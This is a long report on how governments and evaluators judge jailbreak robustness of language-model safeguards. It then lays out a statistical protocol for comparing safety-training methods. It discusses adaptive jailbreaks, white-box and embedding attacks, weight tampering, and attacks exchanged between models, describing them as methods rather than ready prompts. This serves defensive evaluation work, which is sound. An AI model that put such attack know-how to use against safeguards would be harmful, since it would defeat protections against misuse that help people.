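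Developers can use several kinds of evidence, including expert attacks, automated attacks and tests on existing prompt sets. A fixed set of attacks can therefore be part of the evidence, and the summary of the principles doesn't require adaptive testing. The institute also recommends having third parties gather or assess the evidence. Expert attackers can target all the safeguards together or one component at a time, and comparing training methods would require the component tests.

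The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addresses the further question of what to measure and what threshold to set. The accompanying paper, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), works through an answer for an AI assistant that customers use over the internet. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. In the example, attackers hired by the developer estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer puts that estimate into a model of how many people would give up, to estimate the level of risk. Unlike a success rate, this method can distinguish between two products that attackers always break eventually.

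NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a voluntary taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2, last revised in March 2025. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and uses the terms white-box, gray-box and black-box for levels of knowledge. This gives researchers a shared vocabulary for describing attackers, but developers still have to decide which attacker to test against.

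The other is NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), known as AI 800-1. It is a second public draft from January 2025, and NIST accepted comments until March 15, according to its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. An update to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) describes the draft as still active in August 2025.

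In its draft guidance, NIST says misuse risk depends partly on attackers' motives, resources and constraints. It acknowledges that these are hard to reproduce in tests, because a company may lack the time, equipment or rare expertise that a real attacker has, and some realistic tests would be dangerous or unethical. NIST also describes current safeguards as often brittle and acknowledges that few techniques exist for judging whether they are adequate under real conditions. A developer who follows this guidance should therefore be cautious about any single attack success rate, even a low one from a careful test.

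AI 800-1 also focuses on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. Under this approach, the value of a better training method depends on what else attackers can use. If an attacker can download an equally capable model with no safeguards, better refusals on a hosted model prevent less harm than one would expect from their success rate.

### The US position in December 2026

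The US government has restricted access to a model because of a jailbreak, but it hasn't published a standard for how hard a model should be to jailbreak. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. On June 12 the government barred people who aren't US citizens from using it or Claude Mythos, the version without safeguards. It did so because of a jailbreak related to cybersecurity, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were citizens, so it suspended access for everyone. On June 30 Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the restrictions, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Two weeks later it withstood every attack in FAR.AI's test. This result is consistent with improved safeguards, but FAR.AI used different attacks, and nobody has published a comparison of the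 model before and after the suspension.

A June executive order calls for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, as *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) notes. In November, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reported that officials were withholding details of the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the government's testers adapt their attacks, how long they spend on them or what result would worry them.

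Congress is considering three main proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Blocking or approving a model requires a threshold for that model, so these proposals, like the EU's rules, mainly concern whether one system is safe enough.

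### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

The Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which FAR.AI published with its leaderboard in July 2026, has no legal force, but it describes its attacker much more precisely than the official texts do. To meet version 1.0, a model must resist a defined set of common jailbreak techniques, and combinations of them, in requests about mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks. No known or easily found combination should reliably get the model to give useful help with a harmful request.

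The attacker reaches the model through its developer's online service and has a toolkit of public techniques. Timm and colleagues rewrote most of these techniques because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording of well-known prompts, but they didn't tailor the rewrites to any particular model. They excluded every method that searches for a better attack by studying the target's replies or internals. A prompt that another language model has reworded once still qualifies, as long as that other model never sees the target's replies.

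Leaving out adaptive attacks makes more sense for a minimum standard than for a full assessment. Timm and colleagues say that failing the standard proves a model lacks state-of-the-art security, but they don't treat passing as proof that it is secure. They built the standard around defenses that other companies already use in their products, so a developer can't easily argue that it is impossible to meet.

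FAR.AI suggests in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that governments could require the standard when they buy AI products. That would give developers a strong reason to prepare for the particular attacks it tests. Timm and colleagues also recommend that developers broaden their defenses to cover combinations of common techniques. This should help against attackers who use those techniques, but it could make the test less informative about other attackers. FAR.AI held some attacks back and plans to revise the standard, both of which reduce this problem.

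### What the labs commit to and report

Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. A framework describes how a company will manage catastrophic risks, including what safeguards it will add as its models become more capable. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria covering how companies identify, analyze and treat risks, and who is responsible. They note that new laws increasingly build on these frameworks in their reporting requirements. Regulators can therefore end up checking commitments that companies chose for themselves.

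Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all judge safeguards by whether they make a particular release acceptable. Anthropic's framework has numbered levels of protection, and *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* records that the company activated the third level for a new model in 2025. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes safety cases to show that the risk of misuse is tolerably low. OpenAI introduced its own safety cases in November 2026, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

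The Google DeepMind paper states that someone who has the weights may be able to get around many of the safeguards, including refusal training, so the company relies on security measures to stop the weights from leaking. This is reasonable for a hosted model, but it means that a safety case for such a model could succeed even if the training method fails under tampering, as most methods did in the tests by Hossain and colleagues.

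Outside testing is common at these labs, but the results usually concern whole systems. FAR.AI reports in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that it tested GPT-5 with OpenAI and found GPT-5's safeguards related to weapons of mass destruction stronger than those of the earlier model o3. This is evidence that OpenAI's safeguards improved, but not that any particular training method was responsible.

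According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, labs have usually described their safeguards in their own terms and compared each model with the version before it. A lab can therefore report steady progress and still be well behind a competitor. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organization GovAI, likewise finds no agreed way to compare safeguards across models. It recommends that developers use shared tests and report, in a standard form, how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs once they are bypassed. Developers would report this for each way of offering the model, since its protections may differ between platforms.

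### The requirements side by side

The table compares the two EU texts with the UK principles and the Minimal Standard.

| Text | Attacker knowledge stated | Adaptation required | Tampering tested | Budget reported | Independent tester | Comparison between methods addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 (binding) | No | Not explicitly | Not explicitly | Not explicitly | Not explicitly | No |
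| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Depends on the developer's scenarios | Not by name, but techniques must be state of the art | Yes, as an example, depending on the release | To the AI Office | Yes, with exceptions | In general terms, with no test |
| UK principles (voluntary) | Left to the developer, who should state assumptions | No | Depends on the stated requirements | No fixed amount | Recommended | No |
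| Minimal Standard (private) | Common techniques, nothing specific to the model | No, adaptive attacks are excluded | No | Yes, in dollars | FAR.AI runs the test | No, it compares whole products |

The Minimal Standard defines its attacker most clearly, though that attacker is also the weakest. The Code can require much stronger tests, but their strength depends on the scenarios the developer writes and on how strictly the AI Office interprets "state of the art". A regulator could combine the two approaches by publishing a few standard attackers, each with a stated level of access and budget, and requiring developers to run an adaptive test against every attacker that fits how the model is released.

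### Safe enough and safer than

The EU's Code comes closest to covering comparisons between methods. Its preamble encourages regulators to recognize a new approach if a developer can demonstrate that it is at least as safe as the usual one and costs less. The new approach could be a kind of safety training. But there is no rule on how to demonstrate this, so a developer could test both methods with attacks made for the older one, which would favor the newer.

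The exemption for similarly safe models has the same gap. Suppose a developer replaces the safety training in a model it has already assessed and changes nothing else. It can skip new outside testing only if it knows of no difference in the safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially. The Code requires a margin for uncertainty but doesn't require the developer to attack both versions. In tests by Che and colleagues, ELM did best without an attack and worst under tampering. A developer that switched to ELM and tested it only without an attack could honestly foresee no problem.

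Other parts of the Code would help with a fair comparison. Developers report how scores differ between versions of a model, which may have different safeguards. The Code's examples of good practice include using large enough samples, repeating runs, and varying the strength of the prompts and safeguards. A developer could use all of this to compare two training methods under several attackers, but the Code doesn't require it.

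Rules designed for a single system can't simply be reused for comparisons, because a safety margin works differently in the two cases. Let $a$ be the measured attack success rate for method A and $m$ a margin large enough to cover whatever the test missed. If $T$ is the highest acceptable rate, A is safe enough when

$$a + m \le T.$$

The evaluator can be generous with $m$, at the cost of sometimes rejecting a good model. Now suppose that method B has a measured rate of $b$. Leaving aside chance and judging errors, B's true worst case is at least $b$, so A is certainly safer when

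$$a + m < b.$$

With measured rates of 10% for A and 30% for B, this works only if the margin is under 20 points. Published shortfalls have been much larger, including about 90 points for the embedding attack on circuit breakers. A regulator can respond to that uncertainty by approving neither model, but a researcher comparing the methods has to reduce it by attacking both equally well.

Advertising law may apply if a company tells customers that its model is harder to misuse than a competitor's. But it doesn't specify how to test the model against attacks, and it usually doesn't cover claims in research papers. For now, the quality of such claims depends on researchers, reviewers and whoever re-tests them.

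## How to test a claim that one method is more robust

Showing that one training method is more robust than another requires choosing which attackers to test against. Researchers disagree about which to choose, and the choice can determine which method ranks higher.

### Which attacker should decide

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Nasr and colleagues apply the same principle to language models by assuming that the attacker knows how the defense works and has ample computing power. A low attack success rate then reflects the strength of the defense, not the attacker's lack of knowledge or computing power. The best reason to assume this is that people keep attacking a model long after the test. Somebody eventually works out how the defense operates, and new attacks won't resemble those in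 the test. Nasr and colleagues add that a defense that stops almost every attack in a public benchmark often turns out to be one of the easiest to defeat with new attacks.

A cipher can withstand an attacker who knows its design because its key stays secret, but a safety-trained model has no equivalent of a key. If a comparison includes only the strongest attacker, two methods can therefore tie even though one of them stops far more of the people who will actually attack the model. Nasr and colleagues accept that the filters they broke can still block some unsophisticated attackers.

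*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) examines the attackers that companies face in practice. The researchers searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also studied about 9,000 phishing pages that a security company's detector had been unsure about in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and in a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used tricks known for decades. The researchers conclude that real attackers choose the easiest method that works. A defense that stops only poorly informed attackers is still worth having, because most attackers are poorly informed.

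They also want the cost of an attack to include people's time. In a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Which attack was cheaper depends on how the cost of the extra queries compares with the cost of the extra days. Of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at leading security conferences, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

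Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't yet prove the claim in their title. Some attacks may never be recorded in an incident database, and phishing in 2022 is weak evidence about language models in 2026, when AI agents can design attacks. Attackers with few skills can also reuse an expert's work, such as the public attack that broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 15 minutes.

Che and colleagues take their approach from safety engineering. Engineers design buildings to bear several times the expected load, and an evaluator can similarly test a model by changing its weights even if its customers will only write prompts. The harsher test compensates for prompts that nobody tried. This is a sensible way to decide whether one model is safe enough, but it is riskier for comparing methods, because changing the weights is a different kind of attack from writing a prompt, whereas a heavier load is more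 of the same stress. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the two attacks may work through different mechanisms. In their results, RR resisted prompts better than RMU, but a company that used weight tampering as its safety margin would have picked RMU for a hosted service.

Other researchers prefer fixed benchmarks because anyone can repeat them at low cost. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) reports that in image research, which lacked a common test, every new attack seemed to outperform the older ones, but each paper used its own set-up and number of queries. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) argues for larger and stricter tests but also gives the case for small ones: few university groups can afford to run the standard white-box search on thousands of requests, and a small test is enough when the effect is large. One group needed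 only 50 requests to show that attacks adapted to each model succeed very often.

The attacks in a fixed benchmark may suit one method better than the other, and developers can train on them, deliberately or not. A fixed benchmark is still a good way to reject a weak method before spending money on a full comparison.

How a developer releases a model sometimes settles which attacks a comparison should include. If anyone can download the weights, the comparison has to include tampering by attackers with full access, as Hossain and colleagues assume. If a company hosts the model and doesn't offer fine-tuning, ordinary customers can't tamper with it. An embedding attack like Schwinn and Geisler's is then useful mainly for checking results that look too good.

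How a model is released doesn't determine how much attackers will learn about the training method, how many attempts they will make or whether the weights will leak. Even with open weights, the attackers' budget is still unknown. Testers can therefore run several attackers and report each result separately. If method A does at least as well as method B against every attacker tested, it doesn't matter which of those attackers is the most realistic. Readers can also see which assumption the ranking depends on if it changes from one attacker to another.

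### Writing the claim

The first step is to specify the attacker and the attack budget in the claim. For example, "A is more robust than B" might become "on this base model, attackers who know the training method, see only the replies and make up to 20 attempts per request succeed less often against A than against B". In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to specify what counts as success, the population of harmful requests and the conditions under which the attacker works. Without this, they argue, a comparison can resemble a medical trial that compares three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another.

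One paper reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an older one. The new attack got 392 answers to each request and counted as successful if at least one was harmful, while the older attack got only one answer. The same mistake can make a defense look stronger than its rival if its developers allowed attackers fewer attempts than the rival's developers did.

Rando and colleagues suggest that researchers also say whether they are studying real-world security or trying to advance scientific understanding. Researchers who make a claim about security should test it against attackers like the ones the product will face. A scientific comparison can use a narrower problem, such as defending against an attacker who may add only a few words to each request, as long as the claim is limited to that problem.

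The test requests also need checking. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a published test. They judged that OpenAI's policy clearly prohibited answering one and allowed answering two, and that the other seven were borderline. If A's training data treats such topics as forbidden and B's doesn't, B will "fail" more often on these prompts without being any easier to attack. Beyer and colleagues recommend using only requests that most or all developers would consider harmful.

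Testers should settle the test design and the rule for deciding the winner before they see any results. Otherwise they can choose, perhaps without noticing, the attacker or the cutoff that favors the method they like.

### Matching the two models

Both methods should start from the same base model and, as far as their designs allow, use the same training data. If one method needs special data, the claim covers the method together with that data. Researchers should also put the same effort into tuning each method, because carefully tuning a new method while running the old one with default settings gives the new one an advantage. Hossain and colleagues tuned two defenses, and in five of six cases the tuned versions lost less general ability than the default versions.

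The training requests must be separate from the test requests. Beyer and colleagues found that an adversarially trained model looks more robust when the test resembles its training data. They propose that benchmark developers define separate training and test sets and release new test sets regularly, for instance every quarter.

The models also need similar utility and similar rates of refusing harmless requests, since a developer can often lower the attack success rate just by making a model refuse more. Yet Xu and colleagues found that 20 of 28 earlier benchmarks and surveys measured attacks by their success rate alone. Testers can match the models by adjusting the strength of each method until both refuse, say, 5% of a set of harmless requests that look suspicious. Each request needs only one answer, so testers can use a large sample. If no adjustment makes the two models equal, the testers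 should report the difference next to the success rates, because a method may make a model more robust but less helpful.

Small technical choices also have to be the same for both methods. Beyer and colleagues ran the same attack on the same Llama model with several reasonable implementations, which differed in details such as the chat format and numerical precision. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and leaving out the system prompt lowered it to 47%. A difference that large between two set-ups could easily hide a difference between two training methods or be mistaken for one.

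### Attacking both methods equally hard

Testers should make new attacks for each method, using the same number of attempts, amount of computing power and hours of expert work. They should also tune every attack separately for every method, as Hossain and colleagues did with 40 trials per pairing. Similarly, Beyer and colleagues argue that papers comparing attacks often can't make a meaningful comparison unless the budget or the success rate is the same, or one attack is better in every respect.

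Spending equal hours on methods A and B may still test them unequally, because a tester may need longer to understand one than the other. To check for this, testers can plot the best attack success rate so far against the effort spent on each method. If the curve for B has been flat for a week while A's is still climbing, the test probably underestimates A's weakness by more than B's. The testers should then continue with both methods, or say that the comparison isn't finished.

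The next step is to try every attack made for A on B, and vice versa. Attackers can use whichever works, so a request should count as broken if any attack in the combined pool succeeds within the stated budget. This is slightly stricter than judging each model by its worst result, as Abbas and colleagues did with the three versions they tested. For tampering attacks, testers repeat the procedure on the other model instead of reusing the altered weights. Two methods give four combinations of attack and target, and five give 25, but reusing a prompt takes much less work than finding one.

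Testers should also run the attacks on the original, unprotected model. An attack that fails there may be too weak to reveal a difference between the methods.

The testers who make the attacks should be independent of the developers but know how both methods work. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human attackers details of any defenses in the system. They also recommend that academic researchers attack their own defenses, since the inventor of a method is often best placed to find its weaknesses. One test can follow both suggestions if the developers of A and B give the testers their ideas for attacks and the testers try all of them on both methods. Testers get better with practice, which may have affected the results of Li and colleagues, so half should start with A and half with B.

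Finally, the testers should hold back some attacks that neither developer has seen, as the UK AI Security Institute did in the study by Che and colleagues. If A does better on the known attacks but worse on the hidden ones, its developers may have trained it, or chosen its settings, to suit the known ones.

### Checking the judge by hand

An automated judge can create a difference where none exists. Let α be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and *f* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The test will on average report

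$$t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models on which attacks truly succeed for half of all requests, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The reported attack success rates are nevertheless 46% for the first model and 60% for the second, because the judge makes different errors on each. On the first model, it recognizes 76% of real successes and wrongly counts 16% of failed attacks as successes. On the second, it recognizes 90% and wrongly counts 30%. An evaluator who checked only the judge's overall accuracy would miss this difference.

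Real judges have biases of this sort. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million answers. The gap between the judges' success rates varied by up to 24% across four models, even though all four came from the same base model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that, under the unusual conditions of an attack, leading judges agreed with human readers no more often, on average, than a coin flip would. It didn't cover the effects of particular defenses, but it warns that judges may do even worse on the garbled text from circuit-broken models.

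Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defense. To compare methods A and B, readers should check a separate sample from each, preferably without knowing which method produced an answer. They should also check answers that the judge labeled safe. Schwinn and Geisler read 20 such answers and found that three were harmful.

The readers can use these samples to correct the reported rate *m*. If a share *u* of the judge's successes are real, and a share *v* of its failures are successes that it missed, the corrected rate is

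$$u\,m + v\,(1-m).$$

Suppose the judge labels 30% of attacks as successful against each method. For both methods, 5% of the attacks it labels as failures actually succeeded, but 90% of the labeled successes against A are real, compared with only 70% of those against B. The corrected success rates are 30.5% for A and 24.5% for B, so B is ahead by six points. If the readers check 100 answers in each sample, the checking alone gives B's corrected rate a margin of error of about four points, so a closer result would require checking more answers.

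False alarms matter much more when a test makes many attempts at each request. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, and the mistakes are independent, a model that never complies will appear to fail on 63% of requests after 100 attempts each. With that many attempts, somebody has to read at least one apparent success for every request counted as broken.

### How many requests a test needs

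Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for planning the size of a test. With one result per request and different requests for each method, it becomes

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\big]}{(p_A-p_B)^2},$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the true success rates and *n* is the number of requests per method. The 1.96 limits the chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that does exist. For rates of 20% and 25%,

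$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.16+0.1875)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}090.$$

Most safety tests are much smaller, usually 100 to 500 harmful prompts according to Beyer and colleagues. If method A fails on 20% of prompts, the formula implies that a test with 500 prompts per method can reliably detect a worse method only if that method fails on at least 27.5%. With 100 prompts per method, the worse method must fail on at least about 38%.

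Testers can do better by giving both methods the same requests and comparing the results one request at a time. Imagine 1,000 requests on which A fails 200 times and B 250 times:

| | B resists | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A resists | 687 | 113 |
| A fails | 63 | 137 |

On 824 of these requests the two methods do equally well or equally badly, so only the other 176 affect the difference. Some requests are easy to get answered and others are hard, whichever method a developer uses. An unpaired test adds this variation to the noise, whereas a paired test removes much of it. In terms of the formula, pairing subtracts

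$$2\rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}$$

from the bracket, where ρ is the correlation between the two methods' results. In the table ρ is about 0.5, which cuts the number of requests roughly in half:

| True success rates | Requests per method, unpaired | Requests in total, paired, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | 290 | 150 |
| 20% and 25% | 1,090 | 550 |
| 20% and 22% | 6,500 | 3,250 |

Pairing saves even more requests than it appears to, because an unpaired test needs a separate set for each method. However, if the methods fail on unrelated requests, ρ is zero and pairing doesn't reduce the noise. Nobody knows ρ in advance, so testers should estimate it in a small trial. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library that calculates how many requests a test needs, allowing for this kind of correlation.

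These numbers assume independent requests. Counting ten rewordings of one request as ten separate requests makes the margins too narrow. On standard exams with groups of related questions, Miller found that the correct standard error could be more than three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors from typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If so, a published margin of 3 points should be between 5 and 7.5. The same problem arises when testers use a single attack text on every request, because luck in finding that text then affects all the results.

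Testing more requests also can't make up for having only one trained model per method. If success rates varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, two equally good methods would differ by more than 5 points in over a third of comparisons, however many requests the testers used. With five training runs per method, this would happen in only about 5% of comparisons. Testers need the extra runs only if their claim is about the methods rather than two particular models.

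### When to call one method more robust

Testers should report the attacker's success rate for each level of knowledge and each budget, with margins of error. They should call method A more robust than method B without qualification only if A does at least as well at every level they tested and clearly better at one or more. Otherwise, the claim should name the conditions under which A does better.

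"At least as well" needs a definition, because no test can show that two rates are exactly equal. The testers can set a tolerance beforehand, such as 3 points. If *d* is B's success rate minus A's and *e* is the margin of error, A passes at a given level when

$$d - e > -3 \text{ points},$$

and it is clearly better when $d - e > 0$. A small test can't pass this by accident, since its wide margins make the condition harder to meet. If both methods truly fail on 20% of requests, an unpaired test needs about 2,790 requests per method for an 80% chance of passing at one level. Showing that A is no worse than B can therefore take more work than showing that it is better.

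Testing at several levels also makes a false positive more likely. With four independent levels and no real difference, A would look clearly better at one or more of them about 10% of the time. *evalci* includes standard corrections for this, which require stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

In the following invented example, the testers used the same 1,000 requests for both methods. The rates are attack success rates, and the margins assume a correlation of 0.5.

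| What the attacker knows | Budget per request | A | B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old attacks only | 1 attempt | 4% | 9% | +5 (±1.6) |
| The training method and the replies | 20 attempts | 22% | 31% | +9 (±2.7) |
| Also the output scores | 500 attempts | 48% | 49% | +1 (±3.1) |
| Also the weights, but changes only the prompt | 1 hour on a graphics card | 71% | 62% | −9 (±2.9) |

A is clearly better than B in the first two rows, within the tolerance in the third, and clearly worse in the fourth, so under the rule neither method is more robust overall. The testers can say that A is more robust against people who reuse old attacks and against informed attackers who see only the replies and make up to 20 attempts, and that B is more robust against attackers who have the weights and change only the prompt. A company that hosts its model would have good reason to choose A. A developer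 who plans to release the weights should lean toward B, but only after testing both methods against tampering.

An average over the four rows, 36% for A and 38% for B, would have hidden this.

The verdict also depends on trying the attacks made for A on B, and those made for B on A. In the last row, suppose that attacks made for A worked on 57% of requests on A, and attacks made for B worked on 60% on B. When exchanged, the attacks made for B worked on 66% of requests on A, and the two sets together worked on 71%. On B, the attacks made for A worked on only 41% of requests, and adding them raised the success rate only from 60% to 62%. Testers who had not exchanged the attacks would have found A ahead or within the tolerance at every level, and would have declared it more robust without qualification.

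If both methods fail on nearly every request at some level, or the attacks there hardly ever work, the level satisfies "at least as well" but is little help in comparing the methods. Testers should point this out and, if they can, add a level with a larger or smaller budget. They may leave out a level that is irrelevant to the deployment, but they must then exclude it from the claim too.

The rule is strict, so many comparisons will end without an overall winner. If testers apply it to five methods, they may be able to order some pairs but not others, in which case they can't rank all five in a single list. They could instead weight each attacker by how common it is and add up the results, which nearly always produces a winner. A company with good records of attacks on its own product could reasonably do this. But for a general claim about training methods, the weights would mostly be guesses,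 and readers who face different attackers would need different weights.

### What the test costs and how long it lasts

A full comparison takes a lot of computing or human time. Making a separate attack for each of 1,090 requests against each of two methods means 2,180 attacks. The standard white-box search runs the model about 256,000 times per attack, or about 560 million times in total. *HarmBench* reported 20 minutes per attack for the search behind R2D2, and at that rate the attacks would take 30 days if run one after another. People spending up to 30 minutes on each request against each method would need up to 1,090 hours. These figures cover one type of attack at one level of attacker knowledge, on one trained model per method.

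Testers can save money by first running a cheap fixed benchmark and dropping any method that fails it badly. They can then run the automated attacks on the full set of requests and give human attackers a smaller set. A few hundred requests are enough to find a difference as large as the 24 points Li and colleagues measured between circuit breakers and LAT, but too few to find a five-point difference. Beyer and colleagues suggest that each benchmark include a small, fixed subset for everyday experiments, and that researchers still use the full set for headline claims. Researchers who can afford only a small test can still publish a useful result if they say how large a difference it could have missed.

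Publishing hidden attacks lets developers train against them and other people misuse them, but nobody else can check the result if the attacks stay secret. A reasonable compromise is to let a second independent group repeat the test under a confidentiality agreement, then publish the attacks once they are no longer useful. Testing a hosted model also exposes the attacks to its developer, who may log every request. Testers should therefore treat an attack as known after its first use there, unless the developer has agreed not to keep the logs.

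The results also go out of date, partly because companies update hosted models without notice. Xu and colleagues note that attacks can stop working on newer versions within the same model family, so an old set of attacks may make every new model look safe. Open weights don't change after release, but attackers keep improving. A better attack can only raise a model's highest known attack success rate, and it may raise A's more than B's and reverse their order. Testers should therefore report the exact model versions and the test date with every claim, and repeat the comparison when either model changes or when somebody publishes an attack that does much better than those in the pool.

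### Who should do which step

The lab that makes the claim should write it down. It should also train the matched models, since often nobody else has the base model, data and computing power to do so. It should give the testers both models, full descriptions of both methods and its own ideas for attacks. It shouldn't choose the final attacks or the judge, because it has an interest in the result. A lab can still run the whole procedure itself during development to find out whether a new method is worth an outside test.

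Outside testers should make the attacks, try those made for each method on the other, keep the hidden attacks, and check the judge's decisions by hand. They should also analyze the results and publish them whichever method wins. Before they start, a contract should guarantee their payment and their right to publish. Before looking at A and B, they can run a test from *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that compares two samples from the same model. If the procedure finds a clear difference between those samples, there is something wrong with the procedure.

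A regulator can publish standard attackers, set minimum qualifications for testers and decide how long a result remains valid, without running the tests itself or picking a winning method. If a lab asks for lighter rules on the grounds that its new safety training is at least as good as the old, the regulator can require it to submit both models for testing. Reviewers and conference organizers have more influence than regulators over claims that appear only in research papers. Beyer and colleagues want organizers to write such standards into their guidelines and reviewers to reject papers that don't meet them.
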